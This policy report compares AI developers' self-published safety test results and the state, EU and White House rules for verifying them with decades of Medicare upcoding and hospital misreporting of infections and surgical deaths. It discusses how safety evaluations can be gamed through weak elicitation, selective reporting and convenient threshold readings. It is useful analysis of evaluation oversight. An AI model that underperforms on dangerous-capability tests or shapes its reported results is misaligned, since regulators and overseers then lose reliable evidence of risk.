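# How developer-reported AI safety results can be gamed, and what verification can catch it

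## What do AI developers report about safety, and who checks it?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build the most capable AI models run most of the safety tests on those models themselves and publish the results. A test might measure how much help a model gives someone who wants to make a biological weapon, or how often it lies to its user. Each test produces a safety metric, which is a number or a pass/fail result that the developer offers as evidence of how safe a model or the company's own practice is. Lawmakers have begun to rely on these metrics. California has required large developers to publish summaries of their risk tests since January 2026, New York will do so from January 2027, and from 2028 Illinois will also require developers to hire an outside auditor.

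Health care has relied on self-reported data for much longer. Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, pays private insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses, and the insurers report those diagnoses themselves. Hospitals report many of their own infections and complications, which affect their income and reputation. Researchers and auditors have spent decades studying how inaccurate such figures were and which checks caught the inaccuracies. No comparable record exists for AI, where the oldest of the state laws has been in force for less than a year.

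### From a test to a published claim

Most large developers now have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the framework requires extra safeguards or another action, such as holding back a release. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major US developers promised governments that they would follow such frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* follows what several of them did next. The piece is advocacy, written for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, but it includes the companies' replies. One of its cases, from Elon Musk's company xAI, covers every step of the path.

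In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark (a standard set of test questions). xAI chose both the test and the threshold before anyone tested a model under the rule.

Someone at the developer then runs the test, which means choosing which version of the model to use, what instructions to give it and how many tries to allow at each question. Outsiders rarely see these choices. The results of tests for dangerous abilities depend heavily on elicitation, the effort spent getting a model to show the most it can do. With too little elicitation, a model can look less dangerous than it is. People, a script or another AI model then grades the answers, and someone decides how to handle ambiguous answers and runs that crashed.

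One week after publishing its framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a MASK score of 71.9%. The company said the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater in models that carry out tasks on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

Finally, the developer publishes a report, usually a system card, which accompanies the model and describes its tests and their results. Some developers also publish risk reports, which periodically assess the severe risks their models pose and often come in a public version and a fuller private one. Both kinds of document include the scores, some account of the method and the company's conclusion. Companies generally keep the test transcripts, abandoned runs and internal arguments about the threshold to themselves.

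Gallagher's account doesn't suggest that xAI published a false score. The dispute over the coding model is about a judgement on which models the threshold covers, and xAI's reading seems strained if the rule was as unqualified as Gallagher reports. The 49% score, one point under the threshold, may mean that the model is more honest than its predecessors or only that it is better adapted to one benchmark, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

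### What the payer and the regulator cannot see

A California official who reads that a model fell short of a bioweapons threshold has only the developer's report, since the model, the logs and the staff who argued over the result are all inside the company. A Medicare official is in much the same position when an insurer submits a code for diabetes with kidney disease, because the official doesn't see the patient and usually doesn't have the medical chart. Economists describe this as a problem of hidden information between a principal, who relies on a report, and an agent, who writes it and knows more. It does harm mainly when the agent has a stake in what the report contains, as both the insurer and the developer do. An insurer earns more when its members look sicker, and a developer whose model stays under a threshold can release it without the cost and delay of further safeguards.

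Few insiders have described this pressure as plainly as Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy originally committed the company to pause development if it could not meet its own safety conditions, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Explaining the change in a passage Gallagher quotes, Karnofsky wrote that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He also said that, in his view, Anthropic had not made unreasonable calls under that pressure. His remark is therefore evidence of a motive to misreport but not of misreporting, and he had a policy change to defend.

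Lawmakers knowingly accepted this imbalance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's law. Because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then verify their claims. The statute clearly sets out the companies' role, but its provisions for verification are more limited.

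### What counts as gaming

Gaming means improving a reported number without a matching improvement in what the number should measure. It does not require intent to deceive, and a team can do it without noticing. For example, if a team reruns every alarming result in case of a bug but accepts every reassuring one, it will remove errors that make the model look less safe and keep errors that make it look safer. The published figures will then improve although the model has not changed.

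Four different things can lie behind a number that looks too good:

- An honest error is a mistake that nobody wanted, such as a grading script that counts a crashed run as a refusal to help with a weapon.
- Selective reporting leaves every published figure true and omits others that would change the picture. A developer that publishes the best of five runs and stays silent about the other four has done this.
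- A defensible judgement is a choice that a competent person with no stake in the outcome could also have made on the same evidence, for instance placing a borderline result below a threshold and giving the reasons.
- A false statement asserts something that its author knows to be untrue, such as that a test took place when it did not.

These four categories overlap. A company that makes ten defensible judgements, all in its own favour, is close to selective reporting. Outsiders can also often establish that a number is inflated without being able to tell which of the four caused it, so they need more evidence to accuse a company of lying than to say its number is inflated.

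California's SB 53, reproduced in an archive of AI legislation as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), similarly bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so it protects a defensible judgement or a reasonable mistake but not a sincere, careless claim. Selectively reporting true figures can also amount to a misleading statement, but the state would first have to learn that the missing figures exist. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the ban and the exemption almost word for word.

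### What five regimes require

Three US states, the European Union and the White House have each set out what developers should report or have checked. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the Illinois law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in definitions, thresholds and structure.

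| Regime | Status | What the developer reports | What outsiders must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; summary of risk tests with each new model; summaries on internal use, to the state; critical incidents within 15 days | No audit; the developer discloses how far it involved outside evaluators |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California; critical incidents within 72 hours | No audit |
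| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Much as in California; critical incidents within 72 hours | Annual independent audit of compliance |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Applies to companies that sign it | Safety framework, with duties similar to those in California and New York | Left to the companies, on Gallagher's reading |
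| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Internal teams and auditors report to a committee of the company's board | An external auditor assesses internal controls; companies to hire one by 31 December 2026 |

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It focuses narrowly on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Much of what appears in a system card,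 such as scores for bias or flattery, falls outside that definition, and SB 53 does not require companies to publish it.

Within that scope, the developer decides much for itself. It must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including how it defines its own thresholds and how it uses third parties to assess risk. A company that made little use of third parties could apparently comply by saying so. When the developer deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of any outside involvement, which it can do in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes and justifies the redactions where it can. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models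 internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

Whether the law covers a model also depends on a figure the developer holds, the amount of computing used to train it. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions, and the legislature has told it to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered.

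New York's law follows this model but requires faster incident reporting, within 72 hours (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It does not require an audit. Advocates pushed for an audit requirement in both California and New York, but it was dropped from each bill before passage into law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

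Illinois kept the audit requirement. A large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may require the auditor to review them at its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess its internal controls in detail and explain the audit's method. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The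 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report.

Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. That is correct, but auditing compliance is different from checking a result. The auditor examines whether the developer met the duties in one section of the Act. That section also bans false and misleading statements, so an auditor could reasonably ask whether a published risk finding misled its readers, but the Act does not require the auditor to rerun any tests.

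The auditor will also measure the company against a framework that the company wrote, so a developer with undemanding rules can truthfully report that it followed them. Gallagher's example is Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers that have no binding safeguards attached, and predicts that an audit against it would probably find compliance because the document is easy to satisfy. This is a critic's prediction, and no Illinois audit has tested it yet.

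Companies join the EU Code of Practice by signing it. According to Gallagher, the Code and the California and New York laws all give legal weight to company frameworks but leave their content and verification to the companies.

The White House accord promises the widest outside checking but is the least binding. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. The accord creates no legal requirement.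 President Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The September text had no deadlines. They came out of a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Reuters reported the White House's list in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a first board committee review by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because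 a company could meet them all and still hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the controls that the auditor is supposed to assess.

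## What happened when hospitals and insurers were paid by the diagnoses they reported?

Since 1984 Medicare has paid hospitals a fixed price for each patient, set by the diagnosis the hospital reports. Before that, it reimbursed whatever the hospital spent. A fixed price gives hospitals a reason to contain costs, since they keep the difference when they treat a patient for less. But a hospital can also make more money by reporting a better-paid diagnosis, without changing the patient's treatment.

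Upcoding means reporting a more serious or better-paid diagnosis or service than the patient's condition or care supports. After a hospital stay, a doctor writes a discharge summary that lists the main and secondary diagnoses and describes what happened. A coder translates the summary into standard codes, which place the stay in a diagnosis-related group, a category of patients who need roughly similar resources. Medicare pays the hospital the price for that group. The doctor decides how to describe an ambiguous illness, and the coder decides which diagnosis was the main one and whether another counts as a complication. These decisions can raise the bill even if nobody invents an illness. *Upcoding in medicare* distinguishes upcoding from billing for services that nobody performed, which it classes as outright fraud.

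### Hospitals and the price of a diagnosis

Pneumonia was unusually easy to report as a more expensive diagnosis. Medicare paid about $2,000 more for patients in its respiratory infections group than for those in its pneumonia group, and the two conditions are often hard to tell apart. In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (2001, published in 2004 as *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership*), Silverman and Skinner measured the share of Medicare admissions for both conditions that hospitals placed in the most expensive group. Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points in hospitals that remained not-for-profit, 23 points in those that remained for-profit, and 37 points in those that converted to for-profit.

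A change in the patients is unlikely to explain this ordering. A new owner might attract somewhat sicker people, but probably not on that scale. Silverman and Skinner also found some evidence that not-for-profit hospitals in heavily for-profit markets upcoded almost as much as for-profit ones. They attribute a large drop in the expensive codes after 1996 to bad publicity and lawsuits. The drop suggests that hospitals doubted some of their own codes, although a hospital under investigation might also give up codes it believed were right. The study is good evidence of upcoding in the aggregate, but it can't show how many individual bills were false and how many were defensible judgements about an ambiguous illness.

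The economist Leemore Dafny used a 1988 change to Medicare's price list as a cleaner test, in a study released as a working paper in 2003 and published in a journal in 2005. About 40% of the diagnosis codes came in pairs. The top code in each pair covered patients who had complications or were at least 70, and the bottom code covered younger patients without complications. Medicare's analysis suggested that patients without complications cost about the same at any age, so it dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. On average, prices rose by 11% for the top codes and fell by 6% for the bottom codes. Because the size of each price change was unrelated to changes in how sick patients were, Dafny could treat the price changes as close to an experiment.

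Using a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991, Dafny found that hospitals moved patients into the higher-paying code of a pair, and moved more of them where the price gap between the two codes had widened more. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary of the working paper, puts the extra payments at $330 million to $425 million a year. For-profit hospitals were again more likely to do it. Dafny found little sign that care had changed in the affected diagnoses, as measured by total costs, length of stay, surgery, intensive care and deaths in hospital. Hospitals spread the extra money over patients with all diagnoses.

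Some of the new complications were presumably real ones that hospitals had previously left out. Before 1988, a 75-year-old patient went into the top code with or without complications, so hospitals had no financial reason to record them until then. The payment data alone can't separate these real complications from exaggerated ones.

Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1991), in *Has DRG Creep Crept?*, tried to make that separation for Medicare as a whole. Between 1987 and 1988 the average recorded severity of hospital patients, weighted by what each diagnosis group pays, rose by about 3.3%, which cost Medicare $1.5 billion. They concluded that half of the rise came from patients who really needed more resources and the rest from changes in coding and administrative practice. Simple mistakes were also common at the time. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *DRG 89* (1989) reported a 16.5% error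 rate in bills for simple pneumonia. Such errors are evidence of gaming only if they tend to raise payment.

Hospitals don't always respond to such incentives. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* pooled Norwegian data across all paired codes, hospitals and years, and found that a change of 20 percentage points in the share of hospital funding tied to activity barely affected coding. The paper also reports that its price changes were small next to Dafny's, that pooling so many diagnoses could hide upcoding in a few of them, and that Silverman and Skinner's result was sensitive to which diagnosis groups they included. So the pneumonia figures are probably closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

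The problem also persists in American hospitals. Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue?* describes a RAND study of hospital records from five states, which found that an additional 27% of discharges for heart failure and shock were upcoded in 2019 compared with 2011. The article uses "upcoded" loosely, including codes that accurately reflect how ill the patient was, so the figure is an upper limit on upcoding in the strict sense.

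### How Medicare Advantage pays for diagnoses

Medicare Advantage is the part of Medicare in which private insurers provide the coverage. It enrolled about 35 million people in 2025, 55% of those eligible. Here a reported diagnosis affects what Medicare pays for a person's whole year of care, where a hospital's code affects a single stay. The basic formula is short:

annual payment = base rate × risk score

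The risk score is calculated from reported diagnoses and characteristics such as age and sex. A person of average expected cost has a score of 1.0, and each condition that counts towards payment adds a fixed amount to the score. If a plan's base rate is $12,000, the insurer receives $12,000 for the year for a member with a score of 1.0. If it reports one more diagnosis, worth 0.30, the score rises to 1.30 and the payment to $15,600. The insurer receives $3,600 more, though the patient may receive exactly the same care.

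Before paying insurers, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, adjusts the scores twice. It divides them by a factor that keeps the average in traditional Medicare at 1.0, then cuts every insurer's scores by 5.9%, the minimum the law allows, because insurers record more diagnoses. With the 2026 factors, these adjustments reduce the $3,600 to about $3,175. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives a more realistic example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. When his insurer reads his records and adds morbid obesity, the payment it receives rises from $10,943 to $12,911.

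Adding that diagnosis is not necessarily upcoding, because the man may well be obese. Researchers therefore use a broader term, coding intensity, for how many diagnoses an insurer reports for patients at a given level of actual health. The natural baseline is traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly and diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors. But comparing scores directly would mislead, since people who choose private plans may differ in health from people who don't.

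Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, got around this by looking at the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whether they had traditional Medicare or a private plan. When healthy people move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the average within each group changes, but the county's overall average should not, because the county contains the same people. If private plans record more diagnoses for the same people, however, the county's average will rise as the plans gain members. Average scores did rise faster in counties where private plans grew faster, and actual health does not change quickly enough to explain this. Geruso and Layton conclude that people in private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare, and that the difference is larger where insurers and doctors are more closely integrated. Their study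 does not establish which of the two ways of recording illness is more accurate.

### How much of the overpayment comes from coding

The most widely cited current estimate is in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. It projects that Medicare will spend 14%, or $76 billion, more on private plans' members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Most of this extra spending comes from favourable selection, the tendency of people who cost less than their risk scores predict to join private plans. People sometimes wrongly quote the whole amount as the cost of upcoding.

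| Part of the 2026 gap | Percent above traditional Medicare | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable selection | 11 | 57 |
| Coding intensity left after the 5.9% reduction | 4 | 22 |
| Difference before selection and coding | −1 | −3 |
| Total | 14 | 76 |

Favourable selection would exist even if every insurer recorded diagnoses exactly as traditional Medicare does. Only the $22 billion, a little under 30% of the total, has to do with what insurers report. (KFF gives $28 billion for the coding share in 2026, but that appears to be MedPAC's figure for 2025.)

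Coding intensity also varies widely between insurers. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose coding intensity was below the 5.9% reduction, so those plans lost money from a correction designed for other insurers' behaviour. Eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the level in traditional Medicare. Some commenters on the 2027 payment rules asked CMS to make the reduction larger or vary it by insurer. In its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), CMS kept the uniform 5.9% and called it sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with MedPAC's estimate that coding intensity of 4% remains after the reduction.

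That 4% is still a big improvement on the excess of about 10% that MedPAC found in 2022 and 2023. MedPAC attributes much of the drop to V28, a new version of the risk score formula that CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026. V28 removed or narrowed some of the conditions that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. Vascular disease, for example, had been one of the diagnoses insurers most often added from old records, and many of its codes no longer increase payments. CMS could stop paying for categories that were easy to expand without having to show that any particular diagnosis was false.

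The problem may not be solved. The 2026 estimate is a projection from 2024 data, and such projections have changed considerably. In March 2025 MedPAC projected a total gap of 20% for that year, but a year later it revised this to 17%, almost entirely because it had lowered its estimate of coding. Insurers have also had little time to adjust. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, point out that the excess from coding was also about 4% in 2018 and 2019, just after the 5.9% reduction took full effect, and then grew until 2023. They argue that insurers adapted by investing in technology and coding expertise, and report that companies already sell training and AI tools for V28. The timing fits their argument but doesn't prove it. Because the programme has grown, an excess of 4% now costs $22 billion a year, up from $7 billion to $10 billion in 2018 and 2019.

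### Chart reviews

Insurers have two main ways of adding diagnoses that a patient's own doctors did not report. One is a health risk assessment, in which a clinician, often working for a contractor, sees the patient at home or by video and looks for conditions that earlier visits missed. The other is a chart review, in which the insurer or a contractor searches medical records, sometimes with AI, for diagnoses that never reached Medicare. Chart reviews contribute more to coding intensity than anything else. KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* (2025) cites an estimate that they added $24 billion to payments in 2023.

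A chart review can find a diagnosis that a doctor forgot to report, or show that the patient's record doesn't support a reported one. KFF examined a 20% sample of the 2022 data and found that 62% of members had at least one chart review. For 17% of all members, a review added a diagnosis that raised the insurer's payment, while for just over 1%, a review removed a diagnosis that counted towards payment.

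Some of this imbalance could be innocent, since busy doctors may forget to record real conditions more often than they report imaginary ones. But the imbalance varied between insurers. Reviews at Kaiser Permanente added diagnoses that increased payment for 4% of members and removed them for just under 4%, while reviews at UnitedHealth Group added them for 23% and removed them for fewer than 1%. Kaiser may simply have had fewer omissions to correct, but its figures make it harder to believe that reviews naturally find only missing diagnoses. The pattern looks like selective reporting, in which each added diagnosis may be true but the insurer doesn't look for ones it should withdraw. The Justice Department has sued or settled with several insurers over this allegation.

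CMS has now restricted unlinked chart reviews, which don't identify the visit or other service that a diagnosis came from. Health department auditors estimated in 2019 that these reviews had led to $2.7 billion in potential overpayments in 2017, according to Patil and Graham in *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*. Insurers submitted 88.8 million unlinked reviews for 2024 payments, and CMS could not match about 85% of them to any reported visit, even after allowing a three-day difference in the dates.

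In April 2026 CMS decided that diagnoses from unlinked reviews will no longer count towards risk scores for 2027 payments. It made an exception for people who were with a different Medicare Advantage company the year before, because the new insurer may be unable to link a diagnosis to the old insurer's records. The exception does not cover people arriving from traditional Medicare. A small programme for frail older people, which is still changing over to the current reporting system, is also exempt for now. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates that the rule will lower payments by 1.53% on average, compared with 1.78% without the exception for people who switched companies. CMS also dropped a plan to recalculate the risk score formula with newer data. Payments overall will rise by 2.48%, or more than $13 billion, not counting a further 2.5% that CMS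 expects from rising risk scores.

The new rule may have less effect than it seems. KFF found that in 2022 unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that insurers added through chart reviews, and V28 has since removed the payment for many of those. Insurers can also try harder to find a visit to attach each diagnosis to. CMS wants to know which service each diagnosis came from, and says it did not design the rule to reduce scores by a particular amount. It acknowledges that the effect may differ between insurers. Insurers have until at least the end of January 2028 to submit data for 2027, so it will be some time before anyone can measure the result. A Senate bill, the No UPCODE Act, would go much further and exclude diagnoses from all chart reviews and health risk assessments. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it could save $124 billion over ten years.

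### Is traditional Medicare the one getting it wrong?

Insurers argue that the comparison is unfair because traditional Medicare under-records illness. They say its doctors leave out many conditions because they have no financial reason to list them all, which makes private plans' better records look exaggerated.

The first half of this is right, and some of the extra diagnoses are certainly real. Traditional Medicare requires only the codes that support the service a doctor is billing for, and MedPAC itself lists fuller documentation by private plans among the causes of their higher coding intensity.

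But a real diagnosis can still lead to an overpayment, because CMS calculates the value of each diagnosis from spending in traditional Medicare. Suppose doctors there record a certain complication of diabetes only when it is bad enough to need treatment, and these patients cost an extra $3,600 a year. An insurer that searches old records and finds many mild cases will also receive $3,600 for each of those, although they cost much less to treat. All the diagnoses it reported are true, so the insurers' defence is a decent answer to an accusation of lying, but it does little to rebut the claim that Medicare pays them too much.

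Careless records in traditional Medicare also don't easily explain the differences between insurers. If they caused the whole gap, insurers with careful records should all exceed traditional Medicare's coding level by roughly similar amounts. Instead, some are close to that level and others are more than 20% above it. The low-coding insurers could also be keeping careless records, but I know of no evidence for that in the published estimates.

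Those who objected to the rule on unlinked reviews told CMS that some chronic illnesses don't produce a claim every year, some real services never produce one, and smaller insurers struggle to get data from doctors. CMS replied that insurers must report every service they provide, including those that generate no claim, so a diagnosis made at a real visit should have a record to link to. This seems to be a good answer to the first two objections but a weaker one to the third. The 85% of reviews without a match could still include many true diagnoses from visits that insurers failed to report. CMS thinks most of them should have come in as visit records or could be linked to one. If so, much of what looks suspicious is bad record-keeping, but Medicare was still paying for diagnoses that nobody outside the insurer could trace.

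The industry's best current argument is probably that the gap has become small. According to KFF, CMS staff estimated that if V28 had applied in 2022, coding would have raised payments by 1.5% to 2.0% after the 5.9% reduction, compared with 10% under the old formula. Some commenters warned that further cuts could now underpay insurers. KFF suggests that the staff estimate is compatible with MedPAC's 4%, because the two are four years apart and coding intensity tends to grow.

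### Permitted discretion and invented facts

Most of the distortion in these cases seems to have come from choices the rules left open, and less from invented illness. After 1988, hospitals responded to a price difference by classifying real patients differently, and a patient they coded as having a respiratory infection usually did have something wrong with their lungs. Insurers added diagnoses through chart reviews, which Medicare allowed. Heavy coding was normal in the industry, and eight of the ten largest insurers exceeded the 5.9% reduction by at least 5 percentage points in 2024.

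It is unknown how much of the coding intensity came from invented diagnoses. MedPAC names fraudulent data as one cause and says that the available data often make it impossible to separate the causes. Studies that compare averages have the same limitation, since an invented diagnosis raises a county's average score as much as a newly discovered one. The success of V28 doesn't settle the question either, because ending payment for a code removes the financial incentive to report it, whether the diagnosis is real or invented. Telling the two apart would require checking individual patients' records, as Medicare's auditors do for a sample.

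Even that would catch only part of the problem. If the record of the 73-year-old in KFF's example shows that a doctor diagnosed morbid obesity at a visit that year, an auditor will approve the code and the insurer will keep the extra $1,968.

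## What happened when hospitals were judged on quality and safety results they reported themselves?

*The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* (Leder-Luis and Malani, 2025) describes upcoding as a transfer of money to the provider, because the patient gets the right care and only the bill is wrong. Hospitals also report infections, deaths and long waits, and misreporting those does more harm than upcoding. Patients may choose a hospital because of a misleading figure, and the hospital has less reason to fix the problem. These figures are also closer to an AI developer's safety metrics, since hospitals present them as evidence of how safe their care is.

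### Infections that patients supposedly brought with them

Medicare used to pay hospitals for treating infections that patients caught in the hospital. In October 2008 it stopped paying for some of the preventable ones. It still pays if the infection was present on admission, which typically means that staff found it within 48 hours of the patient's arrival. The hospital itself reports where the infection began, so it can avoid losing money by recording an infection caught there as one the patient arrived with. It can also avoid a bad mark by not recording the infection at all.

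Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, looked for this in almost a million Medicare hospital stays from 2009 and 2010. They studied bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in a large vein) and urinary infections from catheters. Claims don't show where an infection really began, so they tested indirectly, by comparing hospitals in eight states with hospitals in the rest of the country. Those eight states, including New York, Florida and Massachusetts, already required hospitals to report adverse events to the state in detail, including the patient's record number and the cause of the event.

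Hospitals in the strict states reported more infections caught in hospital and fewer present on admission, even though they did better on other measures. Fewer of their patients died of heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia, and their staff more often removed urinary catheters promptly after surgery. Differences between patients don't easily explain the pattern, because if patients in the lax states were more prone to infection, hospitals there should have reported more infections of both kinds. A simpler explanation is that hospitals in the lax states recorded some infections caught in hospital as present on admission.

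The strict states might have adopted their rules because their hospitals had unusually many infections. To allow for this, Bastani and colleagues predicted each state's strictness from its tax, spending and labour policies, which have no obvious connection with infections, and the result held.

They estimate that hospitals in the lax states wrongly reported 10,817 infections a year as present on admission, out of 58,520, at a cost to Medicare of about $200 million. The cost is much less certain than the count, because most of it comes from 1,561 bloodstream infections, and the 95% confidence interval for that number runs from 99 to 3,023. The estimate assumes that hospitals in the strict states misreported nothing, so it is too low if they misreported any infections. It also assumes that, after adjustment for medical history, patients in both groups of states were equally likely to arrive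 with an infection. If that is wrong, the true number could be higher or lower.

Direct checks of medical records have produced conflicting results. A review of 80 records at the University of Michigan found that coders often missed hospital infections or listed them as present on admission, while federal inspectors who reviewed a few hundred records across the country found very little misreporting. Both samples are small for such rare events. The national pattern makes widespread misreporting more likely than not, but it doesn't show whether it was deliberate, and Bastani and colleagues leave that question open. A nurse may test too late or forget to tell the coder when the infection appeared, and the resulting claim would look the same as a deliberately false one.

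In October 2014 Medicare added a penalty for hospitals with high rates of hospital-acquired conditions, again using figures that the hospitals report. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) notes in its account of the study that hospitals with higher reported rates may be more truthful and may also give better care, in which case Medicare is partly penalizing hospitals for honest reporting.

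### New York's report cards for heart surgeons

New York started a programme in 1989 that publishes death rates after coronary bypass surgery for each hospital and surgeon. Raw death rates would punish surgeons who take difficult cases, so the state adjusts them:

risk-adjusted death rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate

The expected number of deaths depends on the risk factors that the hospital records for each patient. Suppose a surgeon operates on 200 people and six die, the expected number is also six, and the statewide death rate is 3%. The surgeon's adjusted rate is then 3%. If the hospital records more lung disease and unstable angina in the same 200 people, and this raises the expected number to eight, the adjusted rate falls to 2.25% even though the number of deaths is the same.

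Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in 1995 that recorded risk factors rose steeply after the programme began. The share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic obstructive pulmonary disease went from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991. A chronic lung disease doesn't become more than twice as common in two years, so hospitals must have changed how they recorded it. Some of the new entries were probably real, as with the complications that hospitals added to their bills after 1988. Green and Wintfeld estimated that the rise in recorded risk accounted for 41% of the fall in the state's risk-adjusted death rate.

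A surgeon can also improve the adjusted rate by declining to operate on the patients most likely to die. David Dranove and three co-authors tested for this in 2003. They compared Medicare patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which had a similar report card, with patients in other states between 1987 and 1994. They judged how sick patients were by their hospital spending in the year before admission, which a surgeon can't change by adding risk factors to a form. Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, which suggests that surgeons had become more selective.

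Dranove and colleagues also followed all heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, so their data included patients whom surgeons turned away and the report cards left out. They concluded that outcomes got worse overall, particularly for sicker patients. The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. A systematic review, *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, calls the evidence that average mortality rose by 0.45 percentage points statistically marginal.

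Later work fits the same pattern but doesn't prove it. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* examined patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood. Those in states with public reporting were less likely to receive a mechanical device to support their circulation, and more of them died in hospital. But among patients whose shock came with a heart attack, death rates were not significantly different, and states with public reporting may differ from other states in many ways.

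There is also good evidence that surgery in New York improved. Among patients aged 65 and over, deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York by 1992, compared with 19% nationwide, and the state then had the lowest risk-adjusted rate in the country (California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* summarises the study). Recording extra risk factors could not have reduced the number of deaths, but some of the improvement may have come from turning away the sickest patients.

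Some of the reasons care improved are fairly clear. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) cites an account of four New York hospitals, which found that those publicly named as poor performers used the data to improve, while the others mostly ignored it. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* found that surgeons with the highest patient death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report card. Those departures benefit patients even if the remaining surgeons don't improve.

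More recent evidence on heart surgery is similarly mixed. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) concludes that publication has modestly improved some outcomes but has also brought a tendency to avoid high-risk cases. It is a narrative review and did not formally assess each study's risk of bias. Publication does not always lead hospitals to record more illness. In the Lazio region of Italy, *Regional Outcome Evaluation Program (P.Re.Val.E.)* found no relevant change in recorded additional illnesses between 2012 and 2015, though it could not rule out gaming.

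### Ambulances, emergency departments and waiting lists in England

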